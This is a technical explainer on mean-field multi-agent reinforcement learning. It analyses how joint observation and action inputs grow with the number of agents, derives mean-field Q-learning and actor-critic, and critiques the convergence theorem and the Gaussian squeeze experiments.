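# Mean-field reinforcement learning and the growth of joint input spaces with the number of agents

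## How the inputs of policies and critics grow with the number of agents

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Because the outcome of one agent's action usually depends on what the others do, the learning problem grows with the number of agents, and methods that work for a handful of agents often fail for a hundred. Mean-field reinforcement learning is a family of methods for large populations. It uses an approximation borrowed from physics, so that each agent responds to an average of the others instead of to each one individually.

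The standard formal model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game, in which N agents share an environment. At each time step, the global state s fully describes the environment. Agent i receives an observation o_i, which may reveal all or part of the state, and chooses an action a_i from a set of available actions. The N actions form the joint action, and the N observations form the joint observation. The current state and the joint action determine the probabilities of the next state, and every agent receives a reward. Agents may share one reward, as a team does, or have conflicting rewards. Each agent tries to maximize its expected sum of future rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

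An agent's policy, or actor, maps its observation to an action or to probabilities over actions. A critic, or Q-function, estimates the future reward from taking given actions in a given state. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the policy.

The simplest way to train N agents is to let each learn alone and treat the rest as part of the environment. The trouble is that the rest are learning too. The same action in the same state leads to different results early and late in training, because the other agents' policies have changed in between. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, proposed a remedy that became a template for the field. Given the state and all N actions, the probabilities of the next state do not depend on the policies that produced those actions. So they gave each agent a critic that takes everybody's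 observations and actions as input:

Q_i(o1, …, oN, a1, …, aN)

The policy of agent i still takes only o_i. The critic with the wide input is used only during training, when a simulator can supply all the information, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observation. This arrangement is called centralised training with decentralised execution. The algorithm, MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), stores past steps in a buffer. It trains critic i to match the reward r_i plus γ times the next-step estimate from a slowly updated copy of the critic, and then adjusts agent i's policy in the direction that raises the critic's output. By 2024 MADDPG was no longer widely used, according to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), but many later methods had adopted the centralised critic.

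### Vector length and the number of distinct inputs

Two papers describe the growth of this critic's input differently, and both are correct because they measure different things. *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2018), which introduced mean-field Q-learning, states that the dimension of the joint action "grows proportionally" with N. *Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) states that the input dimension of a Q-function over all agents "grows exponentially".

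Yang and colleagues count the entries in the vector that represents the agents' joint action. A neural network usually takes a discrete action as a one-hot vector, which has one entry per available action, with a 1 for the chosen action and 0 elsewhere. With five actions per agent, ten agents need 50 entries and 100 agents need 500. Gu and colleagues count the possible combinations of states and actions. They work with finite sets of both, where a Q-function amounts to a table with one number for each combination, and every additional agent multiplies the number of combinations. Five actions and ten agents give 5^10 = 9,765,625 joint actions, an example that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also works through. With 100 agents, there are about 7.9 × 10^69.

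Joint observations grow in the same way. If each agent observes only which of ten places it occupies, ten agents need 100 one-hot entries, which can take 10^10 different values, and 100 agents need 1,000 entries, which can take 10^100. With five actions per agent, a critic that takes both observations and actions has 50^10, or about 9.8 × 10^16, possible inputs for ten agents, although each input needs only 150 entries. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) gives the general formula for a system of one global agent and n local agents as |S_g||S_l|^n|A_g||A_l|^n, where S and A are the sets of states and actions for each type of agent.

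A critic's input vector can also grow faster than linearly. Lowe and colleagues note that their critic's input grows linearly with N, but add that this depends on what the joint observation contains. In cooperative navigation, one of their test games, agents on a plane must spread out over a set of landmarks, and each agent observes the relative positions of all the others, which takes 2(N − 1) numbers. The critic concatenates these N lists into 2N(N − 1) numbers, or 180 for ten agents and 19,800 for 100, before counting landmarks and actions. *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) accordingly describes the growth in Lowe and colleagues' critic as quadratic. The quadratic vector takes more computation to process but describes no more situations than a linear one would, since 2N numbers suffice to record the positions of N agents on a plane.

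Jensen and Goppelsroeder (2026) calculate how much computation MADDPG's critics need in *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic*. With n agents, observations of size o and actions of size a, each critic has an input of n(o + a) numbers. Every agent has its own critic, so the total computation in the critics' first layers grows with n². Their variant of MADDPG includes only the k nearest agents in each critic, so its input is k(o + a) numbers. They describe this size as constant regardless of the number of agents, which is true only if o is constant. When each observation lists the whole population, o grows with n, and so does k(o + a).

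A deep Q-network, a common design, has one output node for each available action. A single network that controls a whole team therefore needs one node per joint action, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each would need nearly ten million output nodes. *Decentralized Multi-Agents by Imitation of a Centralized Controller* (2019) avoids this with an architecture in the style of MADDPG that takes the action as an input, and its numbers of input and output nodes grow only linearly.

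### When the policy's input grows

A policy chooses one agent's action, so its output stays the same size however many agents there are. Whether its input grows depends on what the agent observes. If an agent on a grid sees only whether each of the eight cells around it is occupied, it has 2^8 = 256 possible views, whether ten agents or ten thousand share the grid. Gu and colleagues study policies with similarly limited inputs, which are the agent's own state and the share of the population in that state.

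The input grows with the number of agents when each observation lists the other agents, as in cooperative navigation. Long, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use observations that contain the states of all visible agents and objects, and note that other large-scale studies typically simplify the problem by using only local observations. Larger inputs make both critics and policies more demanding to train, and they also make the trained policy more demanding to run. An ordinary policy network also has a fixed input size, so one with room for nine other agents cannot accept a tenth. Long and colleagues avoid this limit with an attention layer, which forms a weighted sum over however many agents are present.

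### What the number of inputs costs

A Q-table learns each entry separately, so a visit to one entry gives no information about the others. Convergence proofs, including that of Yang and colleagues, therefore assume infinitely many visits to every entry. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that N agents with k actions each have k^N joint actions, so the size of a full table is exponential in N. At a thousand steps a second, visiting every joint action once in a single state would take under three hours for ten agents with five actions each, and about 3,000 years for 20 agents.

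A neural network can generalise from the inputs it has seen to those it has not, but how far depends on the task. With ten agents and five actions each, if the team's reward is a sum of separate contributions, one for each agent's own action, then 50 numbers describe it completely and can be estimated from a modest sample. If the reward can depend on the combination of actions in any way, describing it takes 9,765,625 numbers. *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning* (2021) asserts that learning an accurate joint value function requires exponentially more samples as agents are added, which is the worst case. Real tasks fall somewhere in between, and any method that compresses the input relies on its task being close to the kind that few numbers can describe.

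Other agents also add noise to learning, and the noise grows much more slowly than the number of inputs. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, compared two estimates of the policy gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust a policy's parameters. One estimate uses a centralised critic, and the other uses a critic that takes only the state and the agent's own action. They proved that the variance of the first exceeds that of the second by at most

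(n − 1)(εB)² / (1 − γ²)

Here ε is the most that any single agent's choice of action can move the expected return away from its average, and B limits how sharply the agent's action probabilities respond to its parameters. The excess arises because agents try random actions to learn. A centralised critic's estimate changes with each random action of the other agents, whereas a local critic has already averaged over them. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Yang and Liu, 2026) approximates the total variance for a team with a shared reward as the agent's own noise plus (N − 1) times the noise from one other agent. Each update then needs a batch of samples that grows with N to keep the error constant. If each other agent adds as much noise as the agent itself, 100 agents need 100 times as many samples as a lone agent.

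Lowe and colleagues had argued that a centralised critic reduces variance, since it removes the uncertainty about what the other agents did. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for critics based on the agents' histories of observations, the centralised and local versions give the same gradient on average, but the centralised one has higher variance. The two positions can be reconciled, because knowing everybody's actions makes the critic easier to fit but adds the variation in those actions to the policy update. Lyu and colleagues treat this as a trade-off, and they found no significant performance gap between types of critic on most of their benchmarks.

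An agent can reduce this noise without changing the input by subtracting a counterfactual baseline, which is the critic's average estimate over the agent's own alternative actions while the others' actions stay fixed. Kuba and colleagues showed that the bound on the excess variance then no longer depends on the number of agents. However, their proof assumes a critic that gives exact values, which is hard to obtain over 5^N joint actions. That may be why Yang and Liu maintain that noise from the other agents still grows with N under such methods.

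Long and colleagues cite Lowe and colleagues for the stronger claim that the variance of policy gradients can grow exponentially, but Lowe and colleagues proved something different. In their proof, N agents each choose 0 or 1 with equal probability and earn a reward only if all of them choose 1. This happens with probability 0.5^N, or one in 1,024 for ten agents. In all other trials the reward and the estimated gradient are zero, so the policy doesn't change. (The proposition is stated with a reward for any unanimous choice, but then the two unanimous outcomes would cancel and the true gradient at the starting point would be zero.) The variance falls as N grows, but the average gradient falls faster than the standard deviation, so the signal-to-noise ratio drops to about 0.03 for ten agents. The difficulty is that only one joint action in 2^N earns a reward, and a more compact input would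 not make that action more frequent.

### Exchangeable agents: counts in place of lists

Part of the exponential growth comes from recording which agent took which action. This is unnecessary when agents are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two of them changes neither the rewards nor the dynamics. It then makes no difference whether agent 3 went left and agent 7 went right or the other way round, so only the number of agents that went each way matters.

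Liu, Yeh and Schwing (2019) point out in *PIC* that a critic that concatenates observations and actions imposes an arbitrary order on the agents, and that an ordinary neural network gives different outputs for different orders. With four interchangeable agents, the same situation can produce 4! = 24 different input vectors, and the network has to learn from data that they are equivalent. With ten agents, there can be 3,628,800. The critic in *PIC* does not have to learn this equivalence because its output does not change with the order.

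N agents choosing among D actions have D^N possible joint actions but only C(N + D − 1, D − 1) possible count vectors, which list how many agents took each action. The formula comes from representing the agents as N dots in a row and placing D − 1 dividers among them. The dots before the first divider are the agents that took the first action, those between the first and second dividers took the second action, and so on. Each arrangement corresponds to exactly one count vector, and the number of arrangements is the number of ways to choose the dividers' positions from the N + D − 1 positions in the row. For five actions, this gives C(14, 4) = 1,001 count vectors for ten agents and C(104, 4) = 4,598,126 for 100.

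| | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Five actions each** | | |
| Entries in the one-hot joint action | 50 | 500 |
| Distinct joint actions | 9,765,625 | 7.9 × 10^69 |
| Distinct count vectors | 1,001 | 4,598,126 |
| **Ten places each** | | |
| Entries in the one-hot joint observation | 100 | 1,000 |
| Distinct joint observations | 10^10 | 10^100 |
| Distinct count vectors | 92,378 | 4.3 × 10^12 |

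The number of count vectors grows as a power of N (roughly N^4/24 for five actions) instead of exponentially. A single agent's critic has somewhat more possible action inputs, because it keeps the agent's own action separate from the counts of the others' actions. For ten agents, this gives 5 × C(13, 4) = 3,575 combinations. Mean-field Q-learning uses the mean action, which is the counts of the neighbours' actions divided by the number of neighbours.

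The saving is limited because the power of N rises with the number of states and actions available to each agent. A critic that needs to know how many agents are in each of ten places and taking each of five actions has 50 categories to count. The number of possible count vectors is about 6.3 × 10^10 for ten agents and close to 10^40 for 100. Even though 10^40 is far smaller than the 50^100 joint combinations of places and actions, it is still far too large for a table.

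The other condition is that the agents are exchangeable. If ten agents fall into two kinds of five, such as fast and slow, the critic needs separate counts for each kind, and the number of possible counts rises from 1,001 to 126² = 15,876. If all ten agents differ, the number returns to 5^10. Yang and Liu, who train up to 1,500 heterogeneous agents, rule out mean-field methods for their setting for this reason.

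Counting the actions of exchangeable agents compresses the joint action but not the state. The Q-function of Yang and colleagues still takes the global state s, which Shan Yang (2026), in *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony*, points out is the list of all the agents' observations when agents are exchangeable. For 100 agents with ten places and five actions, replacing the joint action with counts reduces the number of distinct inputs from 7.9 × 10^169 to 4.6 × 10^106. Both figures include a factor of 10^100 from the joint observation.

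## Mean-field Q-learning: replacing the joint action with an average

Physicists who study magnets face the same kind of problem, because each atom interacts with its neighbours and an exact calculation has to track every combination of their orientations. Mean-field theory avoids this by treating each atom as responding to the average orientation of its neighbours. Yang and colleagues applied the idea to Q-functions. They replaced Q_i(s, a_1, …, a_N), which takes the global state s and the actions of all N agents, with Q_i(s, a_i, ā_i), which takes the state, agent i's own action a_i and the mean action ā_i of its neighbours.

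### From the joint action to the mean action

The derivation begins with the pairwise factorisation, which is the assumption that agent i's Q-function is an average of terms that each involve one neighbour:

Q_i(s, a_1, …, a_N) = (1/N_i) Σ_k q_i(s, a_i, a_k)

The sum runs over the N_i agents in agent i's neighbourhood. The user of the method chooses the neighbourhood, which could be the nearest agents on a map or all agents. The paper uses Q for both functions, and the lower-case q here distinguishes them. With five actions, q_i has only 5 × 5 = 25 values in each state, however many agents there are.

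The formula leaves out the actions of agents outside the neighbourhood. Yang and colleagues reply that distant agents still count implicitly, because a chain of neighbours links any two agents. But that influence spreads over time, from neighbour to neighbour, and does not put the distant agent's current action into Q_i. The environment therefore still shifts as agents outside the neighbourhood learn, which is the problem that led Lowe and colleagues to the centralised critic.

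The next step replaces each neighbour's action with the average. Each neighbour's one-hot action a_k equals the mean action ā_i plus a deviation δ_k, so a_k = ā_i + δ_k. Suppose three of four neighbours choose up, (1, 0), and one chooses down, (0, 1). The mean action is (0.75, 0.25). Each neighbour that chose up deviates from it by (0.25, −0.25), and the one that chose down deviates by (−0.75, 0.75). The four deviations sum to zero, as deviations from an average always do.

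Yang and colleagues then treat q_i as a smooth function that has a value for fractional vectors such as (0.75, 0.25) as well as for one-hot vectors. Taylor's theorem expands it around the mean action. Leaving out s and a_i, which stay fixed throughout, the expansion is

q_i(a_k) = q_i(ā_i) + ∇q_i(ā_i) · δ_k + ½ R_k

where ∇q_i is the slope of q_i. The remainder R_k = δ_k · ∇²q_i · δ_k depends on the curvature of q_i at some point between ā_i and a_k. Now average this over the neighbours. The first term is the same for all of them. The slope term disappears, because the deviations sum to zero. What is left is

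Q_i(s, a_1, …, a_N) = q_i(s, a_i, ā_i) + (1/2N_i) Σ_k R_k

Dropping the remainders gives the mean-field Q-function, Q_i(s, a_i, ā_i).

Yang and colleagues bound the dropped remainder by assuming that q_i is M-smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most M per unit of distance. R_k then lies between −M‖δ_k‖² and M‖δ_k‖². Two different one-hot vectors are a squared distance of 2 apart, and an average of one-hot vectors is never farther than that from any one-hot vector, so R_k lies in [−2M, 2M]. The error in Q_i is half the average remainder, so it is at most M in absolute value.

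### Where the error lies

The bound contains neither N nor N_i, so adding agents does not tighten it. The error itself need not shrink either. Suppose q is the squared length of the neighbour's action vector. This is 1 for every one-hot vector, so the true average is 1. If half of the neighbours choose up and half choose down, the approximation gives the squared length of the mean action (1/2, 1/2), which is 0.5, whether there are two neighbours or two thousand. With five equally popular actions, it gives 0.2.

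The deviations of similar neighbours cancel, but their remainders need not, although Yang and colleagues expect them to. Each remainder is quadratic in the deviation, so opposite deviations give remainders of the same sign wherever the curvature is the same. In the up-and-down example every neighbour's remainder is 1, so nothing cancels. *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective* (Yang and Wang, 2020), a survey by two of the method's inventors, suggests that a large N can reduce the error through the law of large numbers. That law brings the mean action closer to its expected value, but it does not bring an individual neighbour's action closer to the mean, because each action is still a one-hot vector however many agents there are.

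The approximation error depends on how widely the neighbours' actions spread around their mean. *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Poupart and colleagues, 2020) bounds this error by Lε/2, where L is the smoothness constant (Yang and colleagues' M) and ε limits the average distance between an agent's action and the mean. The method reduces ε by sorting agents into types and computing a separate mean action for each type. If half of the soldiers in an army always attack and the other half always move, the average distance is about 0.71 with a single mean action, but zero with one mean action for attackers and another for movers. The Q-function then takes one mean action for each type.

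There is a simpler way to remove the error, though. The environment only ever produces one-hot actions, so it fixes the value of q at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and leaves its value at (1/2, 1/2) open. The squared length is one way to fill the gap. Another is a linear extension, which sets q at a fractional vector to the weighted average of its values for the pure actions. For the example this gives 1 everywhere. A linear function has no curvature, so M is zero and every remainder vanishes. The same holds for any pairwise function, because collecting the neighbours that chose the same action turns the factorisation into

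Q_i(s, a_1, …, a_N) = Σ_b ā_i(b) q_i(s, a_i, b)

where ā_i(b) is the share of neighbours choosing action b. No Taylor expansion is necessary. Once the pairwise factorisation holds, with the same q_i for every neighbour, the Q-function depends on the neighbours only through their mean action, and exactly so. The remainder measures how badly a particular smooth q fills in values that never occur.

The substantive assumption is therefore the pairwise factorisation. *Many-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (He, Doshi and Banerjee, 2021) also calls it a possible source of significant error. The factorisation rules out any reward that depends on the combination of neighbours' actions. Suppose an agent with four neighbours earns 2 if exactly two of them choose up, and nothing otherwise. When all four choose up, the average of the pairwise terms is q(up), so q(up) must be 0.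 When all four choose down, the average is q(down), so q(down) must also be 0. The average is then 0 for every mixture, including the one that earns 2.

Yang and colleagues' algorithm is less restricted than their derivation. It trains a table or a neural network on the inputs (s, a_i, ā_i) and the returns that followed them, without estimating q_i for separate pairs, so it can store a value of 2 for a share of one half and 0 for the other shares. If the neighbourhood always has the same size, the mean action determines how many neighbours took each action, and a sufficiently flexible network can represent any effect of those counts, pairwise or not. Shan Yang calls the mean action a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary that loses nothing relevant. For the neighbours' actions, this is correct if the neighbours are exchangeable and the neighbourhood has a fixed size.

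In other cases, the mean action loses information that the network needs. One neighbour out of two and 50 out of 100 both give a share of one half, so the number of neighbours is lost when it varies. The mean action also doesn't record which neighbour took which action. If an agent's reward depends on one particular neighbour going up, and one neighbour in four has gone up, the mean action is (0.25, 0.75) whichever neighbour it was. The network can at best predict the average reward over the situations that share that mean action.

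The difference between the derivation and the algorithm also affects how to interpret later corrections to the method. In *Depthwise Convolution for Multi-Agent Communication with Enhanced Mean-Field Approximation*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) treat the dropped remainder as a bias and compensate for it with a learned term computed from messages between neighbouring agents. But a network that fits returns directly has dropped no remainder. If the extra term helps, this is more likely because the messages carry information about individual neighbours that the average leaves out.

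### MF-Q and MF-AC

Mean-field Q-learning (MF-Q) adapts ordinary Q-learning. After each step, it moves the estimate for the situation that just occurred some way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state s′:

Q_i(s, a_i, ā_i) ← (1 − α) Q_i(s, a_i, ā_i) + α [r_i + γ v_i(s′)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the move. Ordinary Q-learning would take the highest Q-value in s′ as the value of that state. MF-Q takes an average over agent i's actions, weighted by the probabilities with which its policy chooses them, and over the neighbours' actions too:

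v_i(s′) = Σ_a π_i(a | s′, ā_i) E[Q_i(s′, a, ā_i)]

The policy π_i is a Boltzmann policy, which chooses better actions more often without ruling out the others:

π_i(a | s, ā_i) = exp(β Q_i(s, a, ā_i)) / Σ_b exp(β Q_i(s, b, ā_i))

The parameter β controls how strongly the policy favours the better actions. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the policy gets closer to always taking the best one. In physics terms, β is an inverse temperature, β = 1/T, so a high temperature T means nearly random behaviour.

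Yang and colleagues print this formula with a minus sign, exp(−βQ), in their Equation 12, but an implementation of MF-Q for rewards needs a plus sign. The minus sign makes actions with lower Q-values more likely. If up has a Q-value of 1, down has −1 and β is 1, the probability of choosing up is 0.88 with a plus sign and 0.12 with a minus sign. The minus would be correct if Q were a quantity to minimize, and it probably comes from physics, where a system is most likely to be in low-energy states. Later papers differ. Yang and Wang print a plus sign, as does *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues copy the minus when they restate the 2018 method but use a plus in their own policy. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) still print the minus in *Hypernetwork-Based Approach for Optimal Composition Design in Partially Controlled Multi-Agent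 Systems*.

The policy also contains a circle. Agent i needs its neighbours' mean action in order to choose, but its neighbours need theirs, which includes agent i's action. Yang and Wang call this a "chicken-and-egg problem". MF-Q breaks the circle by letting each agent respond to the mean action from the previous step. One round of the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Each agent computes the Q-values of its own actions from the state and its neighbours' previous mean action, and draws an action from the Boltzmann policy.
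2. The algorithm averages the actions just drawn to obtain a new mean action for each agent.
3. The environment returns the rewards and the next state, and the algorithm stores the whole step, including the mean actions, in a buffer.
4. For each agent, the algorithm draws a batch of stored steps, computes the target y_i = r_i + γv_i(s′), and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between y_i and Q_i(s, a_i, ā_i).
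5. The slowly updated copy of the network, which supplies v_i, moves a small way towards the current weights.

The fourth step also uses the old mean action. In the paper's pseudocode, the algorithm evaluates the next state with the mean action stored for the current state.

Responding to the previous mean action works less well when behaviour changes quickly. Suppose the agents on a 4 × 4 grid that wraps around at the edges earn more by matching their four neighbours. If their actions form a checkerboard, each agent's four neighbours all did the opposite. If every agent then picks the best reply to the previous mean action, they all switch, which produces the same checkerboard with the colours swapped. Only random exploration can break the cycle. Park and colleagues mention the delay as a weakness and train a second network to predict the current mean action, using the mean actions that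 occurred as labels. Xie and colleagues similarly predict the neighbours' current policies from earlier information.

MF-Q also needs the neighbours' previous actions while the agents act, not just during training. Yang and colleagues assume that each agent can observe these actions.

The second algorithm, mean-field actor-critic (MF-AC), replaces the Boltzmann policy with a separate policy network, the actor. Its critic is the same Q_i(s, a_i, ā_i), and it learns in the same way. The actor's parameters θ move in the direction

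∇_θ log π_θ(a_i | s) · Q_i(s, a_i, ā_i)

which makes an action more likely in proportion to the critic's estimate of it. In the paper's notation the actor takes only s, so the mean action enters the training signal and not the choice of action. An MF-AC agent can therefore act without knowing what its neighbours did last, and the circle does not arise. Training alternates between actor and critic until both settle.

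### Nine agents on a grid

Yang and colleagues illustrate MF-Q with a stateless problem in which nine agents sit on a 3 × 3 grid. The grid wraps around at the edges, so each agent has four neighbours. Each agent chooses up or down and earns a reward of −2 if no neighbour makes the same choice, −1 if one does, 0 if two do, 1 if three do and 2 if all four do.

The nine agents have 2^9 = 512 joint actions. MF-Q needs a table with ten entries for each agent, one for each combination of its own action and the share of neighbours that chose up. Once learning has finished, these entries equal the rewards:

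| Share of neighbours choosing up | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of choosing up | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Value of choosing down | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The paper follows a single update. An agent chooses down, all four neighbours also choose down, and the reward is 2.0. The table's current estimate for this situation is 0.82 and the learning rate is 0.1. Because there is no next state, the future term drops out, and the new estimate is

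0.82 + 0.1 × (2.0 − 0.82) = 0.938

Each visit closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and the true value of 2. Starting from zero, the estimate reaches 0.82 after five visits, and the paper gives it as 0.93 after the sixth. It takes another 45 visits to come within 0.01 of the true value. The paper's formula labels the entry with an up arrow, which must be a slip, because an agent that chose up while all its neighbours chose down would earn −2.

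The example is an easy case for the method because the reward is pairwise. If q is 2 for a neighbour that matches and −2 for one that does not, the average over four neighbours gives exactly the five rewards in the game, and the rewards in each row of the table lie on a straight line. Replacing the neighbours' joint action with the mean action therefore introduces no error here.

### The convergence theorem

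Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, MF-Q's estimates converge to the values of a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can increase its expected return by changing only its own policy. The proof builds on Nash Q-learning, the method in Hu and Wellman's *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2003). At every update, Nash Q-learning treats the agents' current Q-values in the next state as the payoffs of a one-shot game, called the stage game. It computes an equilibrium of that game and uses the equilibrium payoffs as the value of the state. Computing the equilibrium is practical only for a handful of agents, and MF-Q replaces this step with the Boltzmann response to the mean action.

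The theorem covers games with finitely many states and requires the following:

- Every combination of state and actions occurs infinitely often, and rewards stay within a fixed bound.
- The policy keeps exploring for ever but becomes greedy in the limit, which for a Boltzmann policy means that the temperature falls to zero.
- The learning rates shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite.
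- Every stage game that arises during training, in every state, has a Nash equilibrium that is either a global optimum or a saddle point.

The last condition is by far the most demanding. *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (2024) defines a global optimum as a point where every agent receives the highest payoff it could get from any joint policy. On the 3 × 3 grid, all up and all down are both global optima. A saddle point is a Nash equilibrium where an agent would gain (or, in the formal statement, at least not lose) if any of the others departed from the equilibrium. The equilibria of two-player zero-sum games are saddle points because any payoff the opponent loses goes to the agent.

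Many ordinary games have neither a global optimum nor a saddle point. Suppose two agents earn something only if they meet. If they meet at one place, the first agent earns 2 and the second earns 1, and if they meet at another, the first earns 1 and the second earns 2. The game has three equilibria: both go to the first place, both go to the second, or each randomises. No outcome gives both agents their best payoff of 2, so there is no global optimum. In all three equilibria, one agent can hurt the other by changing its policy, so there is no saddle point either. The condition must also hold for the Q-values the agents have during training, which nobody can check in advance.

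Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is strong but argue that it does not appear to be necessary in practice. They cite similar experience with Nash Q-learning and their own tests, in which MF-Q learned well with up to 1,000 agents. Hu and Wellman's evidence on Nash Q-learning is more mixed. They ran two grid games with two players each, and the stage games violated the conditions in both. Learning always converged in the first game, which has a single equilibrium Q-function, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three. Learning can therefore succeed when the condition is violated, but it may be less reliable when there are several equilibria, as is common when many agents have to coordinate.

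The proof that MF-Q's values approach those of Nash Q-learning also relies on the Boltzmann policy being a contraction, a mapping that brings any two starting points closer together and so leads to a single end point. Yang and colleagues state that this holds at a "sufficiently low temperature", but their calculation for two actions requires a high one, T > K/2, where K measures how fast the Q-function changes with the action. The wording makes sense if the low quantity is the inverse temperature β, but Yang and Wang repeat the claim for large β, which is also the wrong direction. *Learning Mean-Field Games* (2019) supports the calculation. It uses the result that the output of a Boltzmann formula with parameter c changes at most c times as much as its input, so a small parameter makes the formula a contraction. Yet the MF-Q theorem also requires the temperature to fall to zero, so it eventually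 drops below K/2. The calculation also compares different actions of the agent while holding the mean action fixed, although the circular dependence runs through the mean action.

In the 3 × 3 grid, if a share x of all agents chooses up, the value of up in the final table exceeds that of down by 8x − 4, so the share in the next round is 1 / (1 + exp(−(8x − 4)/T)). For T above 2, repeating this step leads to x = 0.5 from any start. At T = 4, a share of 0.9 falls to 0.69 and then to 0.59. At x = 0.5, each agent chooses at random and earns 0 on average. At T = 1, there are two stable end points, with about 98% or about 2% of agents choosing up, and the starting share determines which one is reached. The agents then earn about 1.8 each, close to the maximum of 2. So in this game the mapping is a contraction only at temperatures where the agents fail to coordinate. The theorem's conclusion may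 still hold here, since it concerns values and these are the same for all up and all down, but a unique mean action cannot be the reason.

The theorem requires the mean-field approximation to be exact, in addition to its listed conditions. The proof compares MF-Q's estimates with equilibrium values for full joint actions, but MF-Q keeps one estimate for all joint actions that share the same mean action. If two of them have different values in the Nash equilibrium, a single estimate cannot converge to both. Like other results of its kind, the theorem covers the tabular case, while the algorithm normally runs with neural networks.

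Yang and colleagues add a weaker property that they call rationality. If all other agents follow fixed policies, the distribution of their actions in each state is also fixed, so agent i faces an ordinary single-agent problem and MF-Q leads it to a best response. This result does not require the condition on stage games, but it does not cover the period when all agents are still learning.

### The input before and after

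The change to the critic's input is

Q_i(s, a_1, …, a_N) → Q_i(s, a_i, ā_i)

For 100 agents with five actions each, the action part of the input shrinks from 500 entries to ten, five for the agent's own action and five for the mean action. With 1,000 agents, it would shrink from 5,000 entries to the same ten. The state s is the same on both sides, and every step of the derivation holds it fixed. Xie and colleagues list access to the global state as a premise of the method. Yang and Wang note that the mean-field term contains no distribution of states, unlike the corresponding term in mean-field games and mean-field control, which model infinite populations.

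Later papers have adopted the method together with its state input. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Real-Time Decision-Making in Robotic Soccer for Virtual Environments* (2025) uses the pairwise factorisation and the mean action for teams of simulated players, and describes each agent's state-action space as constant in size regardless of team size. The action part does stay constant, but the state part does so only if adding players doesn't increase the number of values needed to describe s.

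## The three test problems of 2018

Yang and colleagues tested MF-Q on the Gaussian squeeze (a resource-allocation game), the Ising model of magnetism, and a battle between two simulated armies. They ran MF-AC only on the squeeze and the battle. Their derivation keeps the global state s in the Q-function, but the squeeze and the Ising model have no state, and in the battle each agent appears to have seen only a fixed-size view of the map. None of the three experiments gave the Q-function a joint observation that grows with the number of agents.

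| Problem | Agents | Input to the Q-function besides the agent's own action |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian squeeze | 100, 500 and 1,000 | A vector that identifies the agent, and the mean action |
| Ising model | 400 | The mean action of the nearest neighbours |
| Battle | 64 in each army | The agent's view and its own features, and the mean action of its army |

### The Gaussian squeeze

Each of N agents chooses an integer from 0 to 9, and the reward depends only on the sum x of their choices:

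G(x) = x · exp(−(x − μ)² / σ²)

Yang and colleagues set μ = 400 and σ = 200. They describe the agents as traffic controllers, each sending up to nine vehicles onto a main road that should be busy but not congested. Because of the factor x, G is highest when the sum is about 445, above μ, and its value there is 423.

*Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compared its two methods, MF-Q and MF-AC, with four others. One was independent Q-learning, in which each agent ignores the others. Two were variants of it that favour actions that have often produced good rewards. The fourth, called MAAC, adapts MADDPG and its centralised critic to discrete actions. Each method's score was the reward its agents earned with exploration switched off. With 100 agents, all six methods did well. With 500 and 1,000, only MF-Q and MF-AC learned anything, and MF-Q learned faster.

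The result for 100 agents carries little information, because the agents nearly solve the task before training starts. Agents that choose at random reach a sum of 450 on average, with a standard deviation of about 29, and earn a reward of about 413, which is 98% of the maximum.

The larger sizes are much harder. To reach a sum of 445, the average choice must fall to 0.89 with 500 agents and to 0.45 with 1,000. G is below 1 for any sum above about 920, and random choices give sums of about 2,250 and 4,500, where G is around 10^−34 and 10^−179.

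Yang and colleagues attribute the success of their methods to the mean action, which they think reduces the noise from other agents' exploration. This is a plausible but partial explanation. An independent learner that chooses 1 gets a different reward each time, depending on choices it cannot see. Given the mean action, the reward for choosing 1 is fixed. MAAC's critic also has all the information it needs, but with 1,000 agents it receives 10,000 one-hot entries and has to learn that only the sum of the actions matters.

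Noise cannot be the only explanation, though. If 500 agents start by choosing at random, their actions will almost never produce a sum with a noticeable reward, so even an agent that knows the mean action has nothing to learn from. The mean-field methods must have reached low sums, but the paper does not explain how.

The squeeze also violates the pairwise factorisation that the derivation assumes. If one of 100 agents chooses 0 and the other 99 also choose 0, the reward is 0. If the other 99 all choose 9, the sum is 891 and the reward is about 2. If the reward were an average of pairwise terms, any mixture of zeros and nines among the 99 would give a reward between 0 and about 2. But if 50 of them choose 9 and 49 choose 0, the sum is 450 and the reward is 423.

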